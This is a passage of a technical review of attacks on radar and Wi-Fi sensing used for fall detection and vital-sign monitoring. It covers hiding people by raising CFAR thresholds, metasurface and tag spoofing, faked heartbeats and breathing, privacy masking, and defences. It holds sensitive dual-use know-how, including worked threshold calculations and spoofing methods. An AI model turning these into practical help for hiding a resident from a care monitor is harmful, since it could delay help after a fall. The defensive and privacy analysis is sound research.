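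In the same work, networks were naturally more resistant to attacks when they were given a cadence-velocity diagram, which shows how often each speed recurs instead of when it occurs. This suits walking, where the arms and legs repeat the same movements. A fall has no such rhythm, and Ratto and colleagues' network misclassified more harmless movements as falls without information about the order of events. A fall detector that used cadence-velocity diagrams might therefore resist attacks better but give more false alarms in everyday use.

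## Hiding a person from the radar, 2023 to 2025

An attacker can also stop the radar from detecting the person at all, so the classifier has no fall to label. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers hid rocks, cars, people and a robot from FMCW radars. Cancelling the real echo with an opposing signal would be the most direct method, but they did not use it because it requires extreme precision.

### Why removing an echo is harder than adding one

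An attacker can add a person by sending an echo strong enough to stand out in a quiet part of the radar's map, but to remove one, the attacker has to counter an echo that the body keeps producing. An equally strong signal could cancel that echo, but a phase error of δ leaves a signal with 2 sin(δ/2) times the original amplitude. To reduce the echo to a tenth of its power, the attacker must therefore keep the phase error within 18 degrees.

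At 60 GHz, the attacker would have to know the position of the chest to within about 0.13 mm throughout each breath. The shoulders and legs also reflect the radar's signal, each with its own phase.

Even a recent, sophisticated attack only adds signals. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, a metasurface reproduced recorded activities for a Wi-Fi sensor. When the attacker also had an antenna in the room, a classifier gave 58 per cent of the fakes the intended label, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the method assumes that nothing else moves during the attack, and the metasurface can't remove the signal's existing paths through the room. To hide someone walking, it would also have to counteract each movement as it happened.

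Two easier approaches are to weaken the person's echo and to raise the threshold an echo must reach to be detected. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RIStealth*, used both against a Wi-Fi intrusion detector that adjusted its threshold to recent background noise. The intruder carried a metasurface the size of a handbag, which at first steered reflections towards the floor. Closer to the detector, the intruder put the panel down, and it added a gradually growing disturbance that raised the threshold. The detection rate fell from 95.1 to 16.4 per cent. The researchers considered full cloaking impractical because existing methods assume a single wave from a known direction, whereas waves in a furnished room arrive from many directions.

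### Tags that absorb or reflect

*MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacked radar with tags that need no power and transmit nothing. Some absorb the radar's signal, some reflect it strongly, and others change its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. The researchers used a simulator to choose the design and position of the tags for each scene. They tested the tags on a commercial 24 GHz FMCW radar in 20 settings, including roads, junctions and car parks, with 17 objects such as people, rocks and cars.

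The attacks succeeded in 97 per cent of trials on distance, 96 per cent on angle and 91 per cent on speed. A large enough measurement error also counted as a success (more than 0.9 m for distance), so these figures don't show how often an object vanished. Separate tests in realistic scenes give a better idea of how well the tags hid or created objects.

| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Hide a rock 3 m from the radar | 88% |
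| Hide an intruder from a radar 2 m up a pole | 93% |
| Hide a pedestrian with a tag on a roadside sign | 89% |
| Hide an object from a moving radar | 92% |
| Create a false obstacle with a tag under a drone | 95% |

The pedestrian carried nothing. The software reported the roadside sign and filtered out the pedestrian's weaker signal. In principle, an object in a bedroom could hide a resident who had no part in the attack. However, the radar could separate objects only if their distances from it differed by roughly 0.75 to 0.9 m. A 60 GHz sensor that sweeps several gigahertz would separate a resident from a nearby object more easily.

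In another test, two people stood in front of the radar, and it detected only the one who wasn't carrying a tag. A similar attack in a shared room could be hard to notice, because the sensor would still detect the other resident.

When the researchers positioned the tags by judgement alone, fewer than 5 per cent of distance and angle attacks succeeded, compared with more than 99 per cent when they used the simulator. Distance attacks still succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time when a tag was within 15 cm of its planned position. A resident who gets up, turns over or falls somewhere unexpected moves much further than that.

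Chen and colleagues also ran a standard CFAR detector on the altered readings, and it still missed the hidden object. An adaptive threshold can't restore an echo that a tag has absorbed. The researchers used a separate test radar mounted on a car or a pole and did not attack a finished security or driving product.

### How one strong echo raises the threshold

CFAR itself gives the attacker another way to hide someone. The usual version, cell-averaging CFAR, compares the strength of each cell in the distance-and-speed map with the threshold

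T = N(P^(−1/N) − 1) × m

Here N is the number of surrounding cells used for comparison, called reference cells, and m is their mean strength. P is the chosen probability that an empty cell will cause a false detection. Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, set P to 0.00001. Their detector used a nine-by-nine block of cells and excluded the central five by five, which left 56 reference cells. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) also uses this formula with 56 reference cells, on simulated FMCW data.

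With these values, P^(−1/N) is 1.228. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 56 gives a threshold of about 12.8 times the mean. If every reference cell has a strength of 1, the threshold is about 12.8, and the radar easily detects a person whose echo has a strength of 40.

Now suppose a metal object produces an echo of 200 in one reference cell. The mean rises to (55 + 200)/56, or 4.55, and the threshold rises to about 58. The person's echo is still 40, so the radar no longer detects it. Each reference cell adds about 0.228 times its strength to the threshold, so a metal echo of just over 120, three times the person's, would have been enough to hide the person.

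This could happen by accident. In the main experiments by Akinwale and colleagues, each cell covered 0.3 m of distance and 0.12 m/s of speed. If a carer pushed a metal trolley about a metre from a walking resident, at the same speed, the trolley's echo would be in the resident's reference cells. The radar would miss the resident but still detect the trolley, because the resident's weaker echo would raise the trolley's threshold only to about 22. The software would report one moving object instead of two, and might monitor the trolley for signs of a fall.

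### Surrounding a real car with false echoes

*MadRadar* (2023) used a transmitter to raise the radar's detection threshold. The attacker knew the target's position and speed but not the radar's settings, so the equipment first observed about six of the radar's frames, estimated the slope and spacing of its chirps, and predicted when the next frame would begin. It then sent a false echo at the target's position and speed, with two deliberate errors. A slightly wrong chirp slope smeared the false echo over an extra 1 to 3 m, and a gradually changing phase step smeared it over a range of speeds. The smeared echo filled the reference cells and pushed the threshold above the real echo.

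The researchers simulated this attack 400 times for each of four vehicle-radar configurations, with the attacker 75 m from the radar. The probability of detection dropped steeply for targets more than about 25 m away, the distance at which the target's echo and the attacker's signal reached the radar with equal power. Nearer targets were harder to hide because their echoes were stronger. A resident only a few metres from a bedroom sensor would also be harder to hide for this reason, but an attacker in the next room would be much closer than 75 m too.

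The researchers estimated the radar's settings accurately enough for an attack "over 95% of the time". They describe these as successful attacks, but the figure isn't the share of targets that disappeared.

They also built a working version from programmable radios. It operated at 1.5 GHz, far below the frequencies of car radars, and could only separate objects at least about 6 m apart. In the first test, a car drove away from a stationary radar at about 9 m/s, with the attacker's equipment 15 m from the radar. The radar lost the car as soon as the attack started, when the car was 50 m away. In a second test, the attacker also added a false car, and the radar detected an approaching car instead of the departing one. A similar attack in a bedroom could hide a resident on the floor and show a false one in bed, but the researchers tested only cars.

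Unpredictable timing gave the radar limited protection. When the researchers varied the start of each frame by up to about 3 microseconds, the attacker could no longer place a false car accurately. But the attacker could detect the variation and spread the interference over about 1,000 m, which still hid the real car. Hiding a target requires less precision than placing a false one, because the interference only has to cover the right area.

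*MadRadar* calls its attack the first to remove real objects from a radar's output, but Ordean and Garcia had already described doing this with noise in 2022, for radars of a known model. *MadRadar* showed that an attacker could do it without knowing the radar's settings beforehand. It attacked only cell-averaging CFAR, although the researchers expected the method to work on other versions of CFAR too.

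### Hiding a walker with moving metal

Akinwale and colleagues raised the threshold without a transmitter, in an attack they call mmVeil. In a first test, a volunteer walked in front of a commercial 60 GHz radar, holding a metal plate off to one side on a rod so that it didn't block the volunteer's echo. CFAR still missed the volunteer. The researchers then replaced the plate's cells in the recording with values from nearby empty cells and ran CFAR again. This time it detected the volunteer, confirming that the plate had hidden them by raising the threshold.

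The radar may detect a single metal plate, just as it may detect the trolley. The full attack therefore used a ring of reflectors turned by a motor. Rotation gave the reflectors slightly different distances and speeds, so their echoes fell into one another's reference cells as well as the intruder's. If all the reflectors return equally strong echoes, any five can hide a sixth, because 5 × 0.228 is more than 1.

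The attacker had to know the radar's position, resolution and CFAR settings. The researchers used a computer search to find arrangements that should work, and the motor had to change speed as the intruder approached. The materials are simple, but these requirements make the attack less practical for an outsider.

In the main experiment, a robot carrying the ring moved towards the radar across an empty car park at about 0.3 m/s, from 15 m to 10 m away. A volunteer later carried the ring from 15 m to 13 m at the same speed. The researchers ran each test ten times and counted the frames in which the radar detected no moving object anywhere.

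| Test | Frames with nothing detected |
|---|---|
| Robot outdoors | 44% |
| Robot in a corridor | 34% |
| Person outdoors | 15% |
| Person outdoors, wearing absorbing foam | 39% |

Without the reflectors, the radar detected the robot in every frame. The person was harder to hide because a human body returns a stronger echo and its parts move at different speeds, which spreads the echo over several cells. A piece of absorbing foam on the person's chest weakened the echo and made the attack much more effective. The researchers suspect that reflections from the corridor's walls, floor and ceiling disturbed the arrangement.

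Small errors in speed made little difference, as the attack still hid the robot in 42 to 44 per cent of frames when it moved at 0.26 to 0.34 m/s. The radar's resolution mattered far more. Across 15 combinations of distance and speed resolution, the share of frames in which the robot was hidden ranged from 0 to 46 per cent. The attack hid the robot in more than 30 per cent of frames in only four combinations, and it stopped doing so once the robot came within 3.4 to 5.6 m of the radar, depending on the combination. Many bedroom sensors are closer to the bed than that. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting which settings were safe, so they recommend testing each one before use.

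### A threshold based on the median

Replacing the mean with the median nearly eliminated the effect. The median is the middle value of the reference cells' strengths, so a few very strong cells hardly change it. In the worked example, one cell has a strength of 200 and the other 55 have a strength of 1, so the median is still 1. With the same number of cells and the same false-alarm probability, the standard noise model gives a multiplier of about 21 for the median. The threshold is about 21 with or without the metal object, so the radar detects the person's echo, which has a strength of 40. To raise the median, an attacker would have to fill about half of the 56 cells with strong echoes. Akinwale and colleagues warn that a more elaborate set of reflectors might do this.

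Two alternative versions of CFAR were slightly more vulnerable to mmVeil because they calculate the threshold from fewer reference cells, which gives each strong cell more influence. Using the median can also reduce sensitivity. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) compares averaging with methods that rank the cells, such as taking the median. Averaging detected targets best when there was no interference, but ranking lost less performance when a second strong target was present. In a bedroom, where a resting person already gives a faint echo, even a small loss of sensitivity could matter.

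A strong echo can also spread far enough to defeat a ranking method without an attacker. *Reliable Clutter Suppression for Slow-Moving Weak Target Radar Detection* (2025) describes a slow target whose echo was nearly 50 times as strong as the background. A motionless object nearby returned a much stronger echo, which spread along both axes of the radar map, and neither averaging nor ranking detected the target in any of ten scans. This scene is closer to a resident lying beside a metal bed frame than the mmVeil tests are. *CT-CFAR* (2025) is also designed for scenes where strong echoes spill into neighbouring cells. It uses truncated statistics, which leave extreme values out of the background estimate.

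Akinwale and colleagues also suggest replacing CFAR with a neural network, because the intruder and reflectors were easy to see in the radar map even when CFAR detected nothing. A network would need more computing power and training data, and it could have a different weakness. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) fixed small reflecting objects to a vehicle and hid it from a neural-network detector with a 93 per cent success rate. The objects changed the pattern of echo strengths that the network used to recognise a vehicle.

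### From a moving intruder to a resident on the floor

None of these experiments tried to hide someone who had fallen, so their relevance to care is an inference. The person in the mmVeil test cooperated, walked at a planned speed and carried the equipment. Hiding a resident this way would be much harder, and staff would probably notice a rotating ring of metal beside a bed. The roadside sign in the *MetaWave* tests is a more plausible model for an attack in a bedroom, because it hid someone who carried nothing.

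mmVeil raised the threshold around a walking intruder, but a fallen resident moves very little, so software that looks for a person on the floor has to detect breathing over several seconds. Moving reflectors might disturb that measurement, but the published results don't show whether they would hide the person or make the sensor report movement. Hiding the person could delay help, and so could reported movement if the software took it to mean that the resident had got up.

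A system that combines many frames would probably have noticed the walking volunteer. The two-metre walk lasted just under seven seconds, and the attack hid the volunteer for only about one second in total. The robot's journey lasted about 17 seconds, with about seven seconds hidden. Software that remembers a recent detection for a few seconds could bridge short gaps, although the averages don't show whether the hidden frames were scattered or consecutive.

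An alert rule that requires detections in most frames could fail even if an attack worked only part of the time. mmVeil hid the robot in 44 per cent of frames. If an attack hid a person on the floor as often, and independently of the radar's usual misses, the average detection rate in the floor tests by Trinh, Thai and colleagues would have fallen from 92 to about 51 per cent with improved processing, and from 82 to about 46 per cent with the sensor maker's processing. If the rule required detections in more than half the frames, the improved system would barely raise an alert, and the other would usually raise none. A lower requirement would make this attack less effective, but more false detections would trigger alerts.

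## Imitating and masking breathing and heartbeat, 2022 to 2026

The body keeps reflecting a radar's signal, which is a problem both for someone who doesn't want their heart rate measured and for an attacker who wants to hide a person. Privacy researchers have therefore mostly left the real echo alone and added false ones, controlling their frequency and phase much as Nallabolu and colleagues did when they faked a breathing person in 2023. In the privacy studies, a snooper owns the radar and the person being observed runs the device that produces the false echoes, while in the attack studies the radar belongs to a hospital or a security system. The false signal can be the same in both cases, so a device built for privacy could also make a care monitor show a sleeping resident in an empty bed.

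### False people in a real home

Shenoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed *RF-Protect* to stop a neighbour from following people's movements through a wall, or a thief from finding out which houses are empty. It uses a reflector to add false people to the radar's picture of the home, just as some web privacy tools hide a user's real searches among fake ones. The researchers rejected jamming because it would also disrupt the household's Wi-Fi and is largely illegal, and metal-lined walls because they would block phone signals.

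Shenoy and colleagues' reflector switches the radar's returning signal on and off, like the tags that Lazaro and colleagues tested. Changing the switching rate moves the false echo nearer or farther. In earlier attacks, the false object always stayed on the line from the radar through the device. Shenoy and colleagues spread six antennas along a wall and switched between them, so their false person could also move sideways. To imitate a person at rest, the reflector shifts the signal's phase in the rhythm of breathing.

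A false person who walked in circles would be easy to discard, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 recorded walks, each about ten seconds long, to generate new ones. They showed 32 people five real and five generated tracks each. The participants judged 93 of the 160 real tracks and 89 of the 160 generated ones to be real.

The target was an FMCW radar that the researchers had built, with seven antennas and a sweep from 6 to 7 GHz. They produced 45 false tracks in a home and 45 in an office. The typical position error was 13 cm in the home and 24 cm in the office, where metal cabinets caused extra reflections. These errors exclude any shift or rotation of the whole track, because a snooper only has to find the movement believable. Someone faking a sleeper in a particular bed would need more precision, because rotating the track by 20 degrees would make a sleeper 3 m from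 the sensor appear about a metre from the bed.

There is less evidence on breathing. Shenoy and colleagues compared about ten seconds of false breathing with a real recording, and the two curves looked alike, but they didn't measure how accurately software would read the false breathing rate. They also list several ways to expose a false person. The network had no information about the floor plan, so a false person might walk through an inner wall. Its echo might not vary in strength as a real body's does. Comparing readings from several radars around the home could also expose it.

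If the reflector always adds two false people, a snooper who works this out can subtract two and recover the true number. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that, in a home with four occupants, a snooper learns much less from the count when each false person is present at random about half the time. A snooper who detects one real breathing pattern and three false ones, and can't tell them apart, has a one in four chance of picking the real one.

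The reflector can also send a trusted sensor a list of false tracks to delete. The researchers demonstrated this with a person walking in one part of a room and a false person in another. A care service could therefore use its own radar while the reflector confuses a neighbour's. But the researchers chose to work below 10 GHz because higher frequencies don't pass through walls easily. The reflector would need different hardware to affect a 60 GHz sensor inside the room.

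### Giving a real person a false heartbeat

Adding false people to a radar's readings makes it harder to tell who is at home, but it doesn't alter the echo from a resident's own chest. In *Anti-Sensing*, Oshim, Doering and colleagues (2025) tried to falsify the radar's reading of a person's heart rate with an oscillator worn on the wrist. They were concerned about ultra-wideband radar, which can measure vital signs through walls. The oscillator moves in a rhythm similar to a heartbeat so that software wrongly identifies its movement as the heart's.

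The researchers chose the speed and size of the oscillator's movement by calculating how a heart-rate network's output would respond. The movement acts as a physical adversarial example, so the attack works without breaking into the sensor's data. But the calculation requires knowledge of the network, and a person worried about a hidden radar is unlikely to know what software it runs. The test with human wearers involved only five people.

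Gao and colleagues object that the oscillator misleads every radar, including one the wearer wants to use. A resident who wore it to hide their heart rate from a neighbour would also give the nurses a false reading. The nurses might not notice, because the method is meant to produce a plausible heart rate.

*MetaHeart* (Zivanovic, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a metasurface that the person doesn't have to wear. It reflects the radar's own wave and varies the phase in the rhythm of a chosen heartbeat. Zivanovic explains in Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* that the user can program any pattern. The university gives the example of an office worker whose employer uses a radar in the worker's computer to monitor breaks and infer stress.

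In laboratory tests with a 77 GHz radar, the overall accuracy was above 98 per cent. The metasurface panel gave a person who was present a false heart rate and made an absent person appear to be there. When the person is present, the radar also receives the real echo, so Zivanovic and colleagues analysed where the panel has to stand within the monitored area.

Making an absent person appear is the more worrying result for care. Zivanovic and colleagues controlled the phase at more than ten times the frequency that Nallabolu and colleagues had used, so a bedroom sensor's short wavelength protects it less than it seemed to in 2023. At such frequencies, a heartbeat is easier to imitate than breathing because it shifts the phase less. At 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 mm, a heartbeat movement of 0.3 mm shifts the phase by about 1 radian, less than a sixth of a cycle, while a breath of 4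 mm shifts it by about two full cycles. Software that detects a sleeper by breathing might therefore ignore a panel that imitates only the heartbeat.

### A shared key for trusted sensors

Gao and colleagues designed PrivyWave so that an authorised sensor can measure a person's heart rate while others can't. The wearer's device and the authorised sensor share a key, a secret list of false heart rates. An inflatable pad in the wearer's chest pocket pulses in a pattern that contains all the listed rates. Every sensor aimed at the chest records the real heartbeat mixed with the false ones. The authorised sensor filters out the listed rates and measures what remains. Without the list, the operator of an unauthorised sensor can only guess which rate is real.

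Suppose the wearer's heart beats 75 times a minute and the key contains false rates of 68, 82 and 91. An unauthorised sensor detects four plausible heart rates, so a snooper has a one in four chance of choosing the real one. Gao and colleagues prove that a snooper who knows everything about the design except the key can hardly do better. The proof assumes that the real and false rates come from the same range of values, with the same probabilities, and that the snooper only listens. A snooper who startled the wearer could watch which rhythm sped up, an attack the researchers leave to future work.

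A snooper might be able to pick out the real heart rate without startling anyone. A real heart rate changes with activity and sleep, whereas the false rates stay the same until the key changes, so someone who recorded for long enough could look for the rate that varies. A relative or carer who knew that the resident's heart normally beats about 60 times a minute could also guess the real rate better than chance.

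The authorised sensor could also lose a real heart rate when it filters out a false one. The proof treats each heart rate as an exact number, but a 30-second recording can separate two steady rhythms only if they differ by at least about 2 beats a minute. A filter therefore removes a band of rates instead of a single one. If each band were 4 beats a minute wide, three separate bands would cover 12 of the 40 beats a minute between 60 and 100. A real heart rate inside one of them could disappear, leaving a gap in monitoring at an unpredictable rate, possibly just as the patient's condition was changing.

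Thirteen people aged 22 to 35 tested the system. They sat about 30 cm from a 77 GHz FMCW radar, and later from a sonar sensor, while a chest strap measured their true heart rate. The researchers processed each recording twice, once with the key and once without. They repeated the radar test with one person in several rooms and positions. The table gives the reported average error and its spread in beats per minute.

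| Test | People | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, main test | 13 | 21.3 ± 10.7 | 5.8 ± 5.2 |
| Sonar, main test | 13 | 42.0 ± 12.4 | 9.7 ± 7.3 |
| Radar, laboratory | 1 | 6.0 ± 12.5 | 0.3 ± 1.5 |
| Radar, office | 1 | 9.4 ± 6.7 | 3.6 ± 1.9 |
| Radar, kitchen | 1 | 0.8 ± 4.5 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |

The key made a large difference in the main test. The pad also worked against both radar and sonar without adjustment, because it produces real movement and doesn't depend on a particular kind of wave. But the authorised radar's error ranged from 0.2 to 17.2 beats a minute across participants. The researchers didn't record the participants without the pad, so the test doesn't show how much of the 5.8-beat error came from the masking. Mura and colleagues found an average error of 3.2 beats for one man sitting still with no pad, which suggests that the masking caused some of the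 error, although they used different equipment.

In the kitchen, Gao and colleagues found that the unauthorised sensor was about as accurate as the authorised one. They call the figures average absolute errors, which count a reading 5 beats too high and one 5 beats too low as errors of 5 each. But absolute errors that average only 0.8 over a few recordings can't have a spread of 4.5, so high and low readings probably cancelled out in the average. A single unauthorised reading in the kitchen could therefore still have been wrong by several beats, and the protection may have failed less completely than the average suggests. The same doubt applies to the very small authorised error in the laboratory.

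PrivyWave is far from ready for a resident to wear. The pad needs an external power supply, and in the tests the participants sat still and the longest distance was 1.5 m. It also does not mask breathing, although Gao and colleagues think a larger pad could.

The pad also creates a hazard because it keeps pulsing if the wearer's heart slows or stops. A sensor with the right key would filter out the false rates and find no normal heartbeat, but one with an outdated key could mistake a false rate for the wearer's and report a healthy value. A sensor might also report a healthy value if the resident left the pad in the pocket of a cardigan hung over a chair, because it could mistake the cardigan for a person. The test covered neither case.

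### Copying another person's chest

The pad and the wrist oscillator are hard to detect from the radio signal because they physically move. The radar receives a real echo of its own chirp, from the right place and with the right delay. Unpredictable chirps make it harder to place a false electronic target, but they don't help against an object that really moves.

In an INFOCOM 2026 study, a research group used a wearable device to deceive a monitor. The group included Yucheng Xie, who had presented a universal attack on activity recognition in 2023. DeFusco describes the study for Yeshiva University in *Researchers Demonstrate How Wearable Devices Could Fake Vital Signs*. The attacker first records the target's chest movements with a millimetre-wave radar in a place they share. The attacker then wears a small programmable actuator under their own clothes to reproduce the target's breathing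 and heartbeat.

The main obstacle is the attacker's own breathing. An actuator on the chest moves with the chest, so the radar measures the sum of the two movements. If w(t) is the wearer's movement and r(t) is the recorded one, the actuator has to produce

a(t) = r(t) − w(t)

When both people breathe with a movement of 4 mm but out of step, the difference between the two movements ranges from −4 to +4 mm, so the actuator may have to travel 8 mm to imitate a 4 mm breath. It also has to react quickly. A chest moves at up to about 3 mm/s during quiet breathing, so a delay of a tenth of a second leaves an error of up to 0.3 mm, which is as large as the heartbeat signal.

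The researchers' device measures the wearer's own chest movement and adjusts the actuator in real time, using machine-learning models to keep the combined movement of chest and actuator close to the recording. In experiments with eight participants over six months, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time across several scenarios. Results gathered over six months are more convincing than those from a single laboratory session, but eight people are too few to show how well the attack works on the bodies and breathing patterns found in a care home.

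The study covers both identity checks and health monitoring, and the same success rate would have different consequences in each. An impostor who fails an identity check can often try again. The device would have to work for hours to hide a patient's deterioration, and a few minutes of failure could trigger an alarm. The device is unnecessary against an ordinary presence sensor, because any person lying in the bed produces human breathing. It matters when the system checks who is there, or when the wearer wants to hide the state of their own body. DeFusco mentions that a sick patient could appear healthy and that false signals could cause unnecessary emergency alerts. A patient might use the device to appear healthy and go home sooner. Somebody else would find it hard to attach a moving device to a patient unnoticed, unless the patient was very confused or sedated.

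Researchers disagree about how hard a heartbeat is to imitate. A Florida State University announcement, *Dr. Xin Liu has a paper accepted by the 2026 IEEE Symposium*, describes a Wi-Fi system that identifies people mainly by their breathing and uses the heartbeat as a second check because it is harder to imitate. In *VoxAnchor*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider the heartbeat relatively easy to fake because it repeats, and throat vibrations during speech much harder. Both can be right, since one compares the heartbeat with breathing and the other with throat vibrations. But MetaHeart reproduced chosen heartbeats at 77 GHz, so a radar shouldn't treat a normal pulse as proof of a living person.

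### Replaying a recorded event

An attacker who imitates one feature of a person, such as the breathing rate, may get others wrong. The fake person created by Nallabolu and colleagues at first failed a test because its echo hardly varied in strength. In November 2026, *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* described a way to reproduce an entire recorded measurement, so the attacker doesn't have to know which features the software examines.

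The researchers tested this on Wi-Fi sensing, not on FMCW radar. The software looks for changes in the radio channel, meaning the combined effect of all the signal's paths from one Wi-Fi device to another. A person adds some paths by reflecting the signal, and a metasurface adds others. The attacker therefore looks for a setting c of the metasurface that satisfies

H(static) + H(metasurface, c) ≈ H(static) + H(event)

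where H(static) is the channel through the empty room and H(event) is the change that a real person would cause. If the two sides match closely enough, any software that reads only the channel will reach the same conclusion as it would for the real event. This is the difference from an adversarial example, which exploits a fault in the classifier. A perfect classifier would also accept this fake.

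The metasurface had 256 elements with two states each, which gives 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so finding the right setting by trial and error is impossible. The researchers measured the channel for a sample of settings and trained a neural network to predict the effect of others. They then searched for a suitable setting for each moment of the recorded event and played the settings back in order.

In an earlier attack called RISiren, a metasurface switched between two settings to imitate the frequency shifts that movement causes. This would have fooled software that looked only at those shifts, but it left abrupt steps in the raw signal that natural movement doesn't produce. The new method followed the original recording in both the frequency shifts and the raw signal.

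The breathing test exploited unencrypted reports that Wi-Fi devices regularly send each other about how a signal arrived. The reports help the transmitter aim its beams, and several published methods estimate breathing from them. An attacker can intercept the same reports to record someone's breathing and learn how the metasurface changes the readings. The researchers recorded a person taking 10 breaths a minute and replayed the pattern. Three published estimators gave 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute from the fake, and 10.5, 10.0 and 10.2 from the genuine recording. The attacker hadn't designed the fake for any of these estimators. The test used only one slow breathing rate, but the close agreement among the three methods supports the claim that the attack doesn't depend on the software.

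The attack was less successful when the attacker couldn't observe the victim's channel directly. In one version, the attacker placed an antenna in the room, mirroring the position of the victim's. In the other, the attacker built a copy of the Wi-Fi set-up in a different room and prepared the fake there. A classifier then tried to recognise five activities: clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It was 92 per cent accurate on genuine recordings from the victim's receiver. The table shows how often it gave other recordings the intended label.

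| Recording | Antenna in the room | Copy of the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own genuine recordings | 91% | 47% |
| Fakes made from those recordings | 58% | 34% |
| Fakes with the moments in random order | 19% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 20 per cent. With the copied set-up, much of the accuracy was lost before the metasurface was involved, because the classifier recognised fewer than half of the attacker's genuine recordings. Errors in the fakes looked like fast movement, so the classifier often labelled the fakes as clapping or walking. These errors particularly obscured slow activities such as sitting down. A fake fall would have to include both the brief high speed and the stillness afterwards, and the stillness could be harder to fake.

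The method also assumes that no real event occurs during the attack. If a resident fell while the metasurface was replaying the signal of someone asleep, the fall would change the channel too, and the combined signal would match neither sleep nor a fall. To make an empty bed look occupied, the attacker would have to start the replay after the resident had left, and by then the system might already have recorded the departure.

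Changes in the room make the prepared settings outdated. In the laboratory, training the network from scratch took about 30,000 measurements, or just over an hour at about 0.13 seconds each. After the receiving antennas were moved slightly, a network already trained on the original arrangement needed fewer than 1,000 measurements, or about two minutes. An attacker could therefore recover from a small disturbance, but only if they can keep observing the channel rather than preparing everything elsewhere. All versions of the attack require somebody to place a panel near the sensing devices.

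A 60 GHz care radar would be a harder target in several ways. It doesn't broadcast reports for an attacker to overhear. It can also locate an echo more precisely. The activity test used a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel. By the earlier formula for range resolution, a radar with that bandwidth could only separate objects at least 7.5 m apart, so a panel anywhere in the bedroom could imitate a chest. With a radar that sweeps 4 GHz, the panel's echo would have to appear to come from the bed. The researchers also found that the attack succeeded less often against sensors with less noise, more antennas and wider bandwidth. These differences don't rule out the attack, because the method reproduces the measurement and MetaHeart has shown that metasurfaces can control phase at 77 GHz.

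### Privacy for the resident and a reliable signal for carers

Residents have good reasons to want some control over who can sense their bodies, since they can't stop reflecting radar signals the way they can take off a wristband. A radar installed to detect falls also records chest movements, which software can use to estimate heart rate, and Gao and colleagues point out that vital signs can reveal stress and emotional states. Shenoy and colleagues warn that companies could use data from smart home devices to set the price of health insurance. A resident who agreed to fall detection hasn't agreed to these other uses. A low-frequency radar can also detect neighbours through the wall, and they may not have agreed to any monitoring.

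A care service needs to know that a breathing signal came from the resident's chest, because staff have no reason to check if a faked signal shows someone asleep. Masking could also cause false alarms. The decoys in the PrivyWave test included rates of 53 and 101 beats a minute, which a monitor without the key might report as a slow or fast heartbeat.

These interests conflict most sharply when the masking is secret. A resident who openly refuses radar can agree on other checks with the staff, such as a cord alarm or regular visits. But if the resident secretly uses a device to imitate normal vital signs, the staff continue to rely on a sensor that no longer measures anything. The resident may have meant to hide their heart rate only from a nosy relative, but Anti-Sensing also hides it from the night nurse.

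RF-Protect and PrivyWave could serve both interests, because they give a trusted sensor the information it needs to remove the false signals. The evidence for PrivyWave is stronger, with measured errors for 13 people, while the published example from RF-Protect shows one person and one false track. MetaHeart might work similarly, since its user knows the programmed heartbeat and could share it, but the sensor would still need to recover the real heartbeat beneath the false one.

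Such designs protect a resident from outsiders, but not from the care service. If the service always holds the key, it can measure everything it could before. Gao and colleagues use a new key for each session, so a resident could in principle withhold the next one. The sensor should then report that it has no permission to measure, rather than display an estimate. For a resident who can't make this decision, someone else would have to hold the key, which again raises Deng Yong's question of who may consent for them.

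The shared information would also need protection, because it determines what the sensor ignores. An attacker who could add an entry to RF-Protect's list might label the real resident's track as false, and the sensor would delete it. An attacker who altered a PrivyWave key could make the sensor filter out the real heart rate and accept one of the decoys. Neither attack would require control over the radio signal. The tests of both systems assumed that the list or key reached the trusted sensor unaltered.

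## Ways to detect or resist a false radar signal

A sensor without a shared key or a list of false echoes can only check each echo's physical properties. Han and colleagues divide the defences for radio sensing into physical, signal and model layers. The model layer, which includes adversarial training, offers little protection against a convincing false echo, because the classifier receives a recording that looks genuine. Most defences therefore begin with the signal the radar transmits.

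### Random phase and frequency hopping

When the radar mixes an echo with the outgoing chirp, it subtracts one phase from the other. If the radar starts each chirp at a random phase, a true echo carries the same random phase, so it cancels out and the radar measures movement as usual. An attacker who generates chirps separately doesn't know the starting phase in advance, so the phase of the false echo jumps at random from one chirp to the next.

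Sun and colleagues tested this on a vehicle radar. Their attacker started every chirp at phase zero while the radar varied its starting phase. The false obstacle, previously a sharp peak, became a smear. Varying the starting frequency also stopped the attacker from producing a usable obstacle. Both changes add almost no overhead to an always-on sensor if its chip supports them, because the radar sends the same number of chirps and measures real objects equally well.

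The smear still contains the attacker's energy, spread over many speeds at one distance. It could raise the detection threshold there, as the deliberately smeared echoes did in *MadRadar*. A strong transmitter that can no longer fake a person might therefore still hide a real one. A median-based threshold should limit this increase as long as the smear stays within one or two range bins.

Randomising the phase or hopping between frequencies at a constant slope does little against a device that returns the radar's own signal. The returned chirp already contains the random phase φₙ, which cancels out just as it does for a true echo. Nallabolu and colleagues expect phase randomisation to have minimal effect on their device for this reason. They expect the same of frequency hopping. If the radar moves its chirp up by 1 GHz, the returned chirp moves up by 1 GHz too, and the beat frequency stays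 the same.

*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* recommends frequency hopping as a defense against metasurfaces, which can't imitate a signal outside their operating band. Hopping therefore defeats a metasurface only when the radar's chirp leaves that band. Indoor radars increasingly use the band from 57 to 64 GHz, which limits how far they can hop. A sensor that sweeps 4 GHz for fine range resolution can move its chirp by at most 3 GHz.

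### Changing the slope

Changing the slope S of the radar's chirp exposes a fake person whose position depends on a frequency shift. A shift F displaces the fake by cF/(2S), so the same shift moves it less when the slope is steeper. The delay of a true echo doesn't depend on the slope.

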